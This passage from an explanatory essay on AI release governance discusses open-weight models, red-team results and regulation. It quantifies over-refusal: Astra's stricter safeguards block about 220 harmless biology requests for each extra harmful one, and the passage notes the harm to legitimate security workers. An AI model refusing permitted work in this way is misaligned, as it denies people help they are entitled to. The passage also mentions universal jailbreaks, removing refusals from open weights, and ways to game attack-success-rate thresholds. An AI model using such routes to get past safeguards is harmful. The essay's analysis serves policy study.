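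This clause has some logic, because blocking an answer achieves little if attackers can get it from a competitor's model. But if every company adopted the clause, each could weaken its safeguards in response to the others while remaining slightly better than the worst. The clause is easier to defend when the competitor has released its model's weights, since the capability will then stay available whatever anyone does.

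### When nobody can take the model back

Most of the options in the table are no longer available once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can patch or recall the downloaded copies. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

For an open-weight model, the repair time in the safety-case calculation is infinite, so one public method for removing the refusals exposes the model permanently. With e equal to 1, the formula gives the full 8 added attacks a year, however many hours the original red team needed. A red-team result on the refusals is therefore almost irrelevant to the worst-case risk.

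A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to base the decision on what the model can do without safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires capability tests to match the access that attackers will have, which can mean retraining the model if the company plans to release its weights. If the model is too dangerous without safeguards, the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge and test whether attackers can restore it, or offer the model only through its own service. It can also publish the weights later, when defences have improved, but it can't withdraw them once they are public, so doubt about the evidence is a stronger reason to wait than it would be for a closed model.

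### What does it cost to block legitimate users?

Stricter safeguards also block people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Its figures for defenders give an idea of the price. In a test of useful defensive work, OpenAI compared ordinary access with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
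|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that demonstrates a flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks on one's own systems | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A security worker without special access gets almost none of the help the model could give with these tasks. That is partly intentional, because an attacker would ask for the same things. But small companies and volunteers who maintain free software are less likely to have the time or paperwork to apply, and they often need the help most. The restrictions are easier to justify if OpenAI approves their applications quickly.

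SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Suppose users send 10,000 harmless biology requests for every ten harmful ones. Moving from Sol's safeguards to Astra's would stop 1.67 more harmful requests and block 370 more harmless ones, so roughly 220 more harmless requests would be blocked for each additional harmful one stopped.

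The real ratio could be very different. Test requests may be closer to the border between harmless and harmful than ordinary questions are, and harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in a thousand. Blocking 220 biologists may be acceptable to stop one serious step towards a weapon, but wholly unjustified to stop one textbook answer. To decide whether a stricter classifier is worthwhile, a developer needs the ASR, the share of harmless requests the classifier blocks, and an expert's view of what the harmful answers would have contained.

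Developers can avoid some of the disruption that safeguards cause legitimate users. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model, which is enough for many ordinary jobs. Limiting Astra's strictest refusals to higher-risk accounts also spares other users, but the company has to identify those accounts correctly, and patient attackers will try to look like ordinary users.

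### Who should decide?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can review it. OpenAI seeks outside tests of its safeguards when it thinks a release warrants them and good testing is available.

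Critics are right that companies grade their own work. OpenAI sets the threshold, chooses much of the evidence, interprets it and profits if the model passes. This doesn't prove that its decisions are bad. The company paused training and delayed Astra at what it calls "great cost", and it published AISI's embarrassing results on GPT-5.6. But it released GPT-5.5 before AISI had verified the fix, and no outsider could have made it wait.

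There are good reasons to leave the first decision with the developer. Its staff know the system best, can change a classifier within hours, and can weigh dozens of results that no simple rule would capture. However, they decide under commercial pressure, with competitors releasing new models every few weeks.

Government testers don't share that pressure, and AISI's work with OpenAI shows how much they can find with deep access. OpenAI describes the safeguard work as a continuing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. That is a good way to improve safeguards over time, but it doesn't require AISI to approve a model before release, so a product can go on sale the day after AISI reports a universal jailbreak in it.

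Giving a government the power to approve every release would fix this but create other problems. Officials may lack the staff to test every model promptly. They may also favour some companies over others, or act on evidence nobody else can examine. The Fable 5 order raised worries about both favouritism and undisclosed evidence, because Anthropic had recently quarrelled with the Pentagon and the order gave no details of the security concern.

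Laws can make the process more predictable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in force. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on legal thresholds for training compute. A model could therefore trigger OpenAI's own rules without triggering the legal ones, or the reverse.

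If the law went further and set a maximum ASR of, say, 1%, a developer could meet it without improving its safeguards by testing easy requests, allowing one attempt per request or using a judge that misses partial answers. A minimum number of expert hours would be harder to manipulate, though a company could still hire mediocre experts. Any fixed number would also go out of date as attackers improve.

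The law could more usefully regulate the evidence behind a release decision. For models above a certain capability, it could require an independent team to attack the final version for a minimum time, and to attack it again after any major fix. The developer would publish the hours spent, the number of serious findings, the repair times, what remained untested, and its reasons for releasing the model. A regulator could block the release for a short, fixed period if the team had reproduced a severe result, and would have to explain the decision to the company and a court.

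This would probably be better than leaving everything to the company or the government, although no country has tried it. It would take developers some days before each major launch. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to send a working copy of the final safeguards to an independent team and wait for its answer.
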